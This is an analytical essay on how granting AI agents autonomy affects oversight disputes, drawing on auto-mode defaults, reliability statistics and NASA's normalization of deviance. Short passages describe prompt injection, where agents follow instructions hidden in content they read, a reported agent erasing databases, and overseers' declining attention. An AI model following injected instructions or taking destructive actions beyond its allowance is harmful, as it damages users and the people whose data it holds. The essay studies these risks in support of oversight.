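# Does granting AI systems more autonomy settle oversight disputes or multiply them?

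## What it means to let an AI system act without asking

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a program that carries out plain-language requests by reading files, writing code and running commands on a developer's computer. By default, it at first requested approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained in March 2026. On August 14 of that year, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier, a second program that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks each action in the developer's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or reach beyond the user's own environment. After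 three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

Anthropic justified the change with several months of tests comparing auto mode with an average user clicking through approval requests. Auto mode was at least as safe on every measure Anthropic tried. For a developer tired of clicking, that probably settles whether a person should approve what a coding agent does. But a security officer could accept every number and still ask why the comparison was with an average user rather than a careful one, or why the company that sells the product should also judge it. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps, although the test data it had published with the August change covered only Claude Code. The announcement raised the question of whether those apps need published tests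 of their own, which had hardly come up in July.

### Permission and ability

For oversight, an AI system's autonomy is how far it is permitted to act without a person approving or directing each action. This often differs from its capability, which is what it is able to do. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a robot that can run a warehouse by itself. That ability does not entitle it to work by itself in a care home, where the people around it, and the harm it could do them, are different.

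Engineers at ExxonMobil have built the separation between capability and permission into company procedure. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two five-step scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows. The company picks a level of permission no higher than the agent's capability, after asking how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would answer for it. One of their systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could carry out the whole repair unsupervised, but the company has a person approve the consequential steps because a badly chosen repair can corrupt data that other systems rely on. A second system helps engineers work through some 20,000 field reports a year. It can do more than advise, but the company lets it only advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong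 choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues offer no figures on whether restricting the systems prevented any harm, so their account is evidence that a firm can work this way, but not that doing so is worthwhile.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were largely self-sufficient but had little self-directedness, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers managed them closely from Earth. The paper uses "under-reliance" for giving a machine less freedom than its competence supports, and "over-trust" for giving it more. Much of the dispute over any particular grant of autonomy is about which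 of these two mistakes someone is making.

Others define autonomy differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats it as the ability to operate without outside guidance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats it as something that emerges from the model, the user and the product together. The second view has merit because actual use can differ greatly from the official setting. During the study period, Claude Code still asked for approval by default, but individual users widened its permissions themselves. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to approving everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Some of that gap may exist because bolder users may keep using the tool longer.

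Even so, permission is the more useful sense of autonomy for studying disputes. Observers can only measure a capacity, but they can ask whoever granted a permission to justify it or take it back.

### Five roles for the person

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by what the user still has to do. They hold that autonomy is a design choice and need not rise with capability. Their five user roles are easiest to see in a single job. Suppose customers named O'Brien cannot log in to a website because the login page mishandles the apostrophe.

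As *operator*, the developer finds the fault and plans the repair. The agent suggests a line of code when asked, and the line goes in only if the developer accepts it.

As a *collaborator*, the developer shares the work with the agent. For example, the developer rewrites the login function while the agent writes the tests. Each can see the other's progress, and the developer can take over the agent's half at any time.

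When the developer acts as a *consultant*, the agent plans and carries out the repair but asks the developer about things it doesn't know, such as whether it should also correct the old accounts that stored the name without its apostrophe. The developer answers and can request changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly.

As *approver*, the developer hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, such as when it needs the database password, or when it is about to take a consequential step, such as pushing the new code to the live site.

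When the developer is an *observer*, the agent finds the bug, fixes it and releases the fix without contacting them. The developer can read the log and hit an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, traces them to a much older ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles. In a well-established objection to such scales, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that a single scale misdescribes real work because one mission contains many functions, and people can divide each of them with the machine differently. Interviews with software organizations support this objection. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one respondent's organization gives agents wide freedom to reverse-engineer and modernize old software,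 while people keep firm control of high-stakes decisions about its architecture.

So it is safer to assign a role to a kind of action than to a whole system. Under Claude Code's old default, for example, the developer approved each command, which Feng and colleagues place at the operator level, but the agent did the planning, which they place at the consultant level. In auto mode, the developer's role is closest to approver, but a classifier now does most of the approving, an arrangement the five roles do not quite cover.

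### The parts of a grant

A grant of autonomy is a decision to let a system do something that a person previously had to do or approve. It has six parts, even if nobody writes them down. In an invented online shoe shop, for example, software reads refund requests and proposes an answer, and a clerk approves every payment. The owner wants the software to pay small refunds by itself.

| Part of the grant | What it fixes | In the shoe shop |
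|---|---|---|
| Scope of action | What the system may do without asking | Pay refunds of up to $40; larger ones still go to a clerk |
| Criterion | The measure by which people judge it fit | The share of refunds that an auditor, rechecking a sample, finds unjustified |
| Threshold | The value of the criterion at which the grant begins or ends | Begins at 2% or less over a trial of 1,000 refunds; ends above 4% in any month |
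| Comparator | The human performance it has to match or beat | The shop's own clerks, who got 3% wrong last year |
| Who decides | The person or body that makes the grant | The head of customer service, with the finance director's consent |
| Withdrawal | How the grant ends, and what happens next | The finance director turns clerk approval back on the same day |

In the trial, while clerks still approve each payment, the auditor finds 14 unjustified refunds among the software's 1,000 proposals. That is 1.4%, well under the limit and less than half the clerks' rate, so the grant goes ahead.

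People can still object to it in several ways while accepting the figure of 14. The shop's most careful clerk gets only 1% wrong, and the software fails when compared with that clerk. The criterion also counts refunds the shop should not have paid but ignores refunds it wrongly refused, which is the error a customer cares about.

A limit on scope may not hold if it exists only as a line in the software's instructions, such as one telling it to stay under $40. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents generally, arguing that instructions may steer behavior but the boundary has to sit in a separate system that can refuse the action. The shop could also leave the software free to act but limit what it can reach, by giving it an account that never holds more than a day's refunds. Feng and colleagues call what an agent can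 reach its agency, and distinguish this from its autonomy. Their example is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching.

Real grants of autonomy tend to leave some terms vague. For Claude Code's auto mode, the comparator is explicitly the average user, and the threshold for granting autonomy is that the mode be at least as safe as that user. The rules for withdrawal within a session are also explicit. Approval requests return after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and a user can change modes at any time. But Anthropic names no result that would lead it to reverse its August decision on the default.

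### When the measure changes

Criteria drift is change over time, for better or worse, in the criteria or thresholds that people use to judge a system. The term comes from a narrower setting. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's output using a tool that turned their standards into automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the output, but they found out what their criteria were by grading. They refined their standards as they went, and even changed grades they had already given. The study was small and covered only one assigned task, but the finding fits the ordinary experience that people seldom know everything they want from a system before they have seen it work. It suggests that changing a standard after a system goes into use does not prove bad faith.

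Some drift is learning, because the new criterion catches real failures that the old one missed or drops a test that experience has shown to be useless. The shoe shop, for example, might discover from complaints that its software turned away sixty customers whose soles had split, and start counting wrongful refusals. It might also drop a second check on first-time customers after finding that the check has never changed an answer. Dropping the check loosens the standard without losing anything of value.

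Erosion is drift in which the standard loosens because nothing bad has happened yet, or because meeting it is inconvenient. For example, the manager might raise the limit from 2% to 5% because there has been no trouble for six months. Or the auditor, who finds the work tedious, might cut the sample from 1,000 refunds to 50, which is harder to spot because the official limit hasn't changed. If the software's true error rate has meanwhile climbed to 4%, a sample of 50 refunds has about a 13% chance (0.96^50) of containing no errors. A manager could then cite that clean audit as a reason to audit less.

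Some drift is neither learning nor erosion, such as a stricter limit that catches nothing new. Telling learning from erosion in an ongoing case requires separate tests, because the difference depends partly on people's reasons, which they may not state or even know.

### Settled and multiplied

A dispute over a grant is settled when the parties stop contesting that threshold. This idea comes partly from the sociology of technology. Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) uses the development of the bicycle to illustrate closure, the point at which argument over a design dies down. Closure may come because someone persuades the others that no problem remains, or because the parties redefine the problem until it stops troubling them. Neither route guarantees a good answer. The dispute over the 2% limit would count as settled whether the shop's clerks dropped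 their objection because 14 errors in 1,000 convinced them or because half of them had left.

A dispute has multiplied when people contest new thresholds, when new parties join in, or when new questions come up. The manager proposes raising the $40 ceiling to $200, and the clerks object. The shop's bank, which had no interest before, complains about fraud. Somebody asks who bears the loss when the software pays a thief. A question counts only once someone with a stake presses it, since people could ask endless questions about any decision, and every decision would then multiply disputes.

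A grant of autonomy can settle some disputes and start others. People may stop arguing about a $40 limit while arguing fiercely about a $200 one. A grant can also do neither, and leave the same people arguing over the same number. An account of any field needs to explain which thresholds people stopped fighting over, which new fights began, and whether the standard improved with experience or eroded in the meantime.

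### Four fields

Coding agents write and run software. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes some organizations that let AI complete code inside components people have defined, and one that lets it help draft requirements, tests and legal analysis. Self-driving cars carry passengers on public roads with a regulator's permission, which the regulator can withdraw, as California did on November 11, 2026, when it barred the robotaxi company Waymo from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the ban followed repeated incursions into active construction zones. Online platforms let software remove posts before anyone has looked at them, so its mistakes affect both people whose legitimate posts vanish and people who see the harmful posts it missed. Trading firms let programs send orders to an exchange faster than anyone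 could approve them, so people set the limits beforehand and answer for the orders afterwards.

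## The view that a good record settles the question

One way to handle disputes over autonomy is to base an AI system's permissions on its record. People give the system narrow permissions at first and expand them if it makes few mistakes. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, applies this idea to agents. Under its principle on human oversight, people step in at set points, chosen by how risky an action is and how easily someone could reverse it. They can relax the approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. The Consensus advises developers to base that decision on measured performance instead of fixing an agent's autonomy in advance.

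Industry has similar schemes. *The Agentic Trust Framework*, from an industry group called the Cloud Security Alliance, has agents rise from "Intern" to "Principal" by passing a series of promotion gates. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a design in which agents earn permissions by staying reliable and lose them when their performance drops. AWS also sells the software for running such a scheme. Meta has promised to automate more of its content moderation once its AI systems do better.

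### Why disputes might fade

The case for earned autonomy begins with the drawbacks of the alternatives. Someone who has to approve every step of a long job tends to stop reading the requests, so the approvals take time and catch little. Keeping an agent read-only avoids that problem but prevents it from doing most of what it could do. Basing autonomy on a track record can avoid both problems without requiring anyone to trust the developer's promises. Skeptics can also accept a track record as a test more easily because it can count against the system.

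People who hold this view expect arguments to fade because granting an AI system more autonomy lets people test their opinions about it. In the invented shoe shop, the clerks might warn that customers will pass off worn-out shoes as faulty and that the software will refund them. After the software has paid refunds for six months, the auditor can count how often that happened. If it was rare, most clerks will probably move on to other worries. The complaints about split soles, which neither side had predicted, also give everyone a real failure to fix. When the shop considers the next grant, the argument is narrower and better informed.

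This is a reasonable account of how people learn to trust a new colleague or a new machine. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to extend trust this way, informally, when they switch off approvals. But the record has to be long enough to test the predictions people care about, and the Singapore principle doesn't specify how long that is.

### What a clean record proves

Statistics gives a simple answer for a record with no failures in it. Let p be the unknown chance that a system fails on any one trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which so long a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

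(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, because an unseen side effect may still exist.

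By this rule, a clean audit of 50 refunds at the shoe shop rules out only error rates above roughly 6%, but the shop meant to withdraw the permission at 4%. Showing a rate below 2% would take about 150 refunds without an error. The original trial is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 2.2%, slightly over the limit. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) describes the same problem for programs trained to carry out landings, where approval based on the observed success rate can be overconfident when there are few trials.

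Some schemes for earned autonomy require very little evidence. In *Earned Autonomy*, a developer's demonstration of an agent that handles refunds, the agent qualifies for full autonomy with a 95% pass rate on at least 12 samples, subject to a person's approval. With exactly 12 samples, it has to pass them all, since 11 out of 12 is only 92%. Yet an agent that got one refund in five wrong would still pass 12 in a row about 7% of the time. A manager who saw "100% pass rate" on a promotion request could easily miss how weak the evidence was.

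The rule also assumes the trials are independent, and they often aren't. A coding agent that makes the same routine change to 300 similar files has not passed 300 separate tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

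The value of a clean record also depends on whether anyone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. Even a log that catches every failure may lack the necessary detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can either allow a maneuver or intervene. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't show which happened. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

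### From refunds to road deaths

When a harm is rare, the rule of three requires a very long record. The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013, driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* calculates how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. Dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million gives about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

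That is the easy case, because it assumes no deaths. If some deaths occur, showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles. Far fewer miles are needed for more common harms.

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
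| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements are harder to detect. Kalra and Paddock estimate that if cars were only 5% safer than people, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to detect the difference in deaths.

The number of clean miles needed to settle the question is inversely proportional to the rate of the harm. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so settling the question for injuries takes about a seventieth of the driving. At 3.9 million clean miles, the fleet would have matched human drivers on injuries, but the same miles would only rule out death rates above 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the human rate.

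A good record should settle disputes about minor crashes well before it settles disputes about deaths. Waymo's crash record now covers more than 270 million driverless miles, which is enough for firm comparisons on injury crashes. It is still slightly short of the 275 million miles needed for a firm comparison on deaths, and that minimum assumes there were none.

Someone defending earned autonomy could reply that if a car injures far fewer people, it probably kills fewer too. This is sensible, and safety engineers often have to reason this way, but it assumes that the ratio of injuries to deaths is roughly the same for machines as for people. The assumption would fail for a car that avoids nearly every minor collision but occasionally doesn't recognize a stopped fire truck at highway speed. The disagreement is then about the assumption rather than the record, and driving more miles will test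 the assumption only slowly.

The choice of 95% confidence is also open to argument, and a regulator can't settle it by looking at the record. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. The mileage needed to demonstrate a death rate falls to about 64 million at that level and rises to about 420 million at 99%.

Kalra and Paddock recommended other kinds of evidence, such as simulation, together with pilot projects, scheduled safety reviews and regulations designed to change as knowledge improved. They did not conclude that self-driving cars should stay off the road. Their approach fits the idea of earned autonomy fairly well, except that regulators would have to grant some autonomy before the driving record could show much about deaths.

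### When the software changes

All these calculations treat the system as fixed. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list post, pointed out that the RAND argument assumes that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. In practice, both do. If the 100-car fleet got new software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. That is just enough to show that a version matches human drivers on crashes, provided it had none. It is less than half the mileage needed for injuries and about a 150th of that needed for deaths. A much larger fleet would drive more miles with each version, but still far fewer than its total mileage.

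A system's record depends as much on the setting as on the software. A good driving record in dry suburbs is weaker evidence about how the software will drive in a snowy city. Giving a system more autonomy also changes its setting, which is a problem for the view that the old record justifies the new permission. While clerks must approve every refund, they catch some of the software's mistakes before any money leaves, and a thief has to fool both the software and a clerk. Once the software can issue refunds on its own, a thief only has to fool the software. A higher refund limit will also attract more ambitious thieves.

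Human supervision can also make the earlier record hard to interpret. When a test driver grabs the wheel, engineers have to work out what the car would have done otherwise. Salako and Muhammad make the same point about automatic safety monitors, noting that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. In both cases, the answer usually comes from a simulation and depends on how accurate that simulation is.

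### How much of the record carries over

Discarding the whole record after every update would be just as unreasonable. Developers can run regression tests, which repeat old test cases on the new version to check that nothing has broken, and they can replay recorded situations through the new version. If it handles everything the old one did, that is some reason to think it is no worse. Regulators already use this kind of argument. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite the American route for approving a medical device as substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and a French railway rule that changes must leave safety at least as good as before.

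Suppose an old program is known to fail once in 1,000 uses, and an assessor is 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. In the most cautious calculation by Littlewood and colleagues, the replacement's expected failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, because there is a 10% chance that it is worse, and if so it might fail every time. Testing the new program lowers that figure, but passing the old program's tests cannot rule out failures that nobody thought to test for.

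They also found that using the old program's reliability estimate as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new one is certainly better. In an invented example, engineers think an old program is equally likely to be flawless or to fail once in 10 uses. The new version is equally likely to be flawless or to fail once in 1,000 uses, and it passes 100 tests. Engineers who started from the old program's estimate would conclude that the new version was almost certainly flawless, since a program that fails once in 10 uses would hardly ever pass 100 tests. But a program that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass them about 90% of the time, so the tests barely separate the two possibilities. The expected failure rate is nearly 180 times what the engineers calculated.

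A more recent method gives the old record partial credit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, imagine a self-driving car that has driven in a city through the winter and will drive there in summer. The assessor states only a few beliefs, including 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous for the car than winter. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety consistent with those beliefs and the driving record.

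In their example, the claim is that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer driving scenarios. After 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, only as much as about 120 more clean summer scenarios would, and further winter driving adds less and less. These figures are illustrative, not measured on a real car. The example is also favorable, because the car moves to an easier season and its software stays the same. Granting a system more autonomy usually moves it to harder work, where 90% confidence that the new setting is no worse would be difficult to defend. The authors leave software updates to future work.

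Gradual release addresses the problem by limiting how much harm a mistaken judgment can do. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose keeping the risk acceptable at each stage of a rollout and using safe operation so far as evidence for moving to the next. The assessor then has to show only that the next stretch of driving will be acceptably safe, a much smaller claim than lifetime safety.

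By the rule of three, 10 million miles without a death puts the upper bound on the death rate at roughly 30 per 100 million miles, far above the human rate. At that bound, another 100 million miles would mean 30 expected deaths, but another 1 million would mean 0.3. A regulator could reasonably allow the smaller step without believing that the cars were as safe as human drivers. If every stage added a tenth to the total mileage, expected deaths at the upper bound would stay at 0.3 per stage as long as no deaths occurred. Starting from 10 million miles, the fleet would need 35 such stages to pass 275 million, even if miles driven by every earlier version of the software counted in full.

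## The view that each step opens new disputes and lowers standards

If a fleet builds up its mileage in 35 stages, people can argue at each stage about whether it should continue. Critics of earned autonomy tend to conflate the claim that every grant starts more disputes than it ends with the claim that the standard drops a little each time. These claims need different evidence, because either could be true without the other. The shoe shop could face a dozen new disputes once its software pays refunds, and end up with a stricter rule. It could also cut its audit sample to 50 without any dispute.

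### Where new disputes come from

Wider permission exposes a system to new kinds of cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list beforehand everything an agent might do. With a $40 limit, the shop's software mostly handles sandals and slippers. Raising the limit to $200 brings in hiking boots that someone wore for a week in the mountains, and people who agreed about slippers may disagree about how much wear is acceptable in a boot.

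Clerks also settle borderline cases without anyone noticing. A customer who returns an item two days late because of a hospital stay gets a refund, and one with no excuse doesn't. Once small refunds no longer go to clerks, somebody has to write down what counts as an excuse, and people can then object to the written rule. Something similar happens with coding agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that part of their oversight now takes place before the agent starts, when they configure it and plan the work. The rule-writing also never quite finishes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, comparing NASA with the US Forest Service, observed that both have many rules but can't write one for every situation.

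An AI agent's speed can turn a small mistake into a large dispute. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that an agent's error can cascade because agents act fast and across many systems at once. A clerk who wrongly believes that sale items are refundable might refund three customers before a colleague points out the mistake. An agent making the same mistake could refund 400 overnight, and the shop would then have to decide for the first time whether to ask for the money back.

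Some of the people affected by a grant of autonomy had no part in making it. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the coding company Replit that erased databases. Anyone whose records are in such a database has a stake in what the agent is allowed to delete, even if they have never heard of the agent.

These mechanisms are plausible, but none of these works compares the number of disputes before and after a grant of autonomy. Some disputes may be short-lived. A written rule on late returns, for instance, might cause a month of argument and then prevent years of it. Others expose unfairness that already existed. For example, a customer turned away by the strictest clerk never knew that another clerk would have given a refund.

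A defender of wider autonomy can reply that more disputes mean more scrutiny, and counting disputes can't rule that out. The trend is more informative. If the shop logged complaints, appeals and rule changes, and each rise in the limit produced fewer contested questions than the last, the claim that grants multiply disputes would be wrong for that shop. It would also be wrong if similar shops that kept their clerks saw the same increase in complaints.

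### How NASA came to accept burned seals

The claim about falling standards has a famous precedent in the space shuttle Challenger, which disintegrated 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A joint in a booster rocket had failed. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch them at all. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traces how that expectation changed.

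| When | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a ring | Kept flying, and left the damage out of the next top-level flight review |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal if the first one failed | Reclassified the joint as lacking a reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Burns on two more joints | Accepted burns up to a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
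| January 1985 | Gas had blown past the first ring on the coldest launch so far | Judged the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A ring had burned to 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was damaged | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight |
| January 1986 | The repair was still unfinished | Marked the problem closed five days before the launch, which managers later called an error |

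The burn found in June 1985 was nearly twice the predicted maximum. Managers explained that the prediction had assumed the first ring would seal, but it hadn't. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to them that if the analysis was wrong for that joint, near the rocket's nozzle, it was also suspect for the joints between the booster's segments.

Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) describes a repeating cycle in which engineers found unexpected damage and treated it as a sign of danger. They analyzed it, concluded that the joint could stand it and recommended flying, and a formal review accepted the risk. When the shuttle came back safely, the damage became part of normal experience, so engineers judged the next burn against the last accepted one instead of the original design. Vaughan considers the first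 acceptance the critical one because it set the precedent for the rest.

The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Clean flights followed damaged ones, which made each repair look successful. The cold of January 1985 seemed too unusual to recur. Later that year, burns appeared on nearly every flight, and engineers took the regularity as proof that they understood the joint. The night before Challenger lifted off at 36°F, managers compared temperatures only among the flights with damage and saw no pattern. When the Commission looked at all flights, it found damage on all four launches with O-rings at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

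Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan had expected to find misconduct but concluded from the archives that NASA's managers had followed every launch rule. The Presidential Commission put more weight on poor communication, finding that the people who approved the launch didn't know the recent history of the O-rings. If Vaughan is right, following procedure would not protect a system for granting autonomy from falling standards. NASA lowered its standard through its own procedure, in a series of decisions that each looked reasonable and would have felt like learning to the people involved.

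In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam insulation struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the same decline in standards as before Challenger, with past experience serving as an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger problem. But the Board found no written record of growing concern about foam, whereas there had been plenty of written concern before Challenger. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo six months before that launch that the seals could cost lives. Standards fell before both accidents, with little dispute before Columbia, so a lack of disputes is poor evidence that oversight is working.

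The two disasters are a selected sample, and nobody has written a comparable history of the anomalies that NASA accepted without harm. Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that NASA always stopped flying to fix faults it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Standards slipped on ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. NASA's top administrators didn't stop this, because they depended on the project teams for evidence. The internal safety staff depended on NASA for budget and authority, and an outside safety panel was independent but inspected only at long intervals.

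### From O-rings to AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI. He is particularly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison quotes Rehberger's core argument that companies let a language model's output trigger consequential actions even though they know the model won't reliably follow instructions, especially with an attacker involved. Usually nothing goes wrong. Over time, companies lower their guard or drop human review because "it worked last time," and they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

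That mistake is even easier to make with attackers than with O-rings. Every launch tested the joints to some extent by putting them under pressure, but an agent can read a million harmless emails without meeting a skilled attack. The comparison is also loose because Willison describes normalization as what happens when organizations get away with ignoring safety protocols, whereas Vaughan's central point was that NASA followed its protocols. A company that drops human review without analyzing the risk is less careful than NASA was, and stricter compliance might actually help it.

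It is harder to show that companies are lowering their standards. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports a survey by the software company JumpCloud, in which the share of organizations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share allowing such actions with no person involved rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud sells software for controlling access to company systems, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm. The figures also show only that organizations let AI do more without review. If agents improved enough in those months, dropping some of the reviews may have been justified.

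### Overseers who lose practice

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a standard can also fall while every number stays the same, because the people applying it get worse at it. An agent's overseer has to follow its plan, its use of tools and a fast stream of text while trying to get a job done. Attention fades over a session of approvals. Over months, the overseer does less of the underlying work and loses the skill needed to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer." The shoe shop could keep its 2% limit for years, but an auditor who no longer handles returns might seem as busy as ever and still pass refunds that would once have looked wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) makes the related point that a person can keep reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details.

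Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, approvals from a tired overseer who accepts anything fluent will push the next version toward confident, easily skimmed plans. Those plans are harder to scrutinize, which makes careless approval more likely. They present the loop as a risk and don't claim that anyone has observed it in a deployed agent.

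Only some of their evidence concerns agents, and that part is thin. The main source is the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and treated passing tests as proof that its code was correct. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the authors' company, and Passi is an author of both papers. The rest is largely developers' own accounts of feeling bored and distant from the code. This evidence can show that people take shortcuts, but not that their skill has declined.

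The more direct evidence of decline comes from other technology. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of doctors' skills after they had used AI in colonoscopies, and one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but neither involved agents. They also cite research from 1995 on operators who lose track of an automated process, and from 2013 on bored supervisors of unmanned vehicles. The underlying idea is Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* adds flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55%, even though the pilots had the information they needed to catch the fault. The pattern is consistent enough to take seriously, but an autopilot does one well-defined job, and nobody knows how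 well the findings transfer to a developer who supervises a different task every hour.

People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, though Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. This difference shows that agents are harder to oversee, but people may still learn to do it.

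Lost skill may also be recoverable. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls the loss of an existing skill the most visible kind of harm and in principle the simplest to treat, since the practice can be restored. Pilots likewise have to fly regularly without the autopilot to keep their skills. But restoring practice helps only people who once had the skill. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recalls Bainbridge's worry that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would lack. A developer who starts out supervising agents has no earlier practice to restore.

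As one safeguard, Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers plant known errors in an agent's work, much as airports insert images of fake threats into baggage scans to see whether screeners catch them. This would also test their thesis that oversight degrades the overseer. The thesis would be wrong for a particular job if overseers caught as many errors after a year with agents as they did at the start, and as many as colleagues who still did the work by hand.

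### How much a quiet record counts

People who invoke Challenger sometimes go too far and dismiss clean records altogether. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where the first safe shot "is little comfort for the next," as Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes him. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the comparison possible only in hindsight, because a roulette player knows that death may be imminent and NASA's staff did not believe it was.

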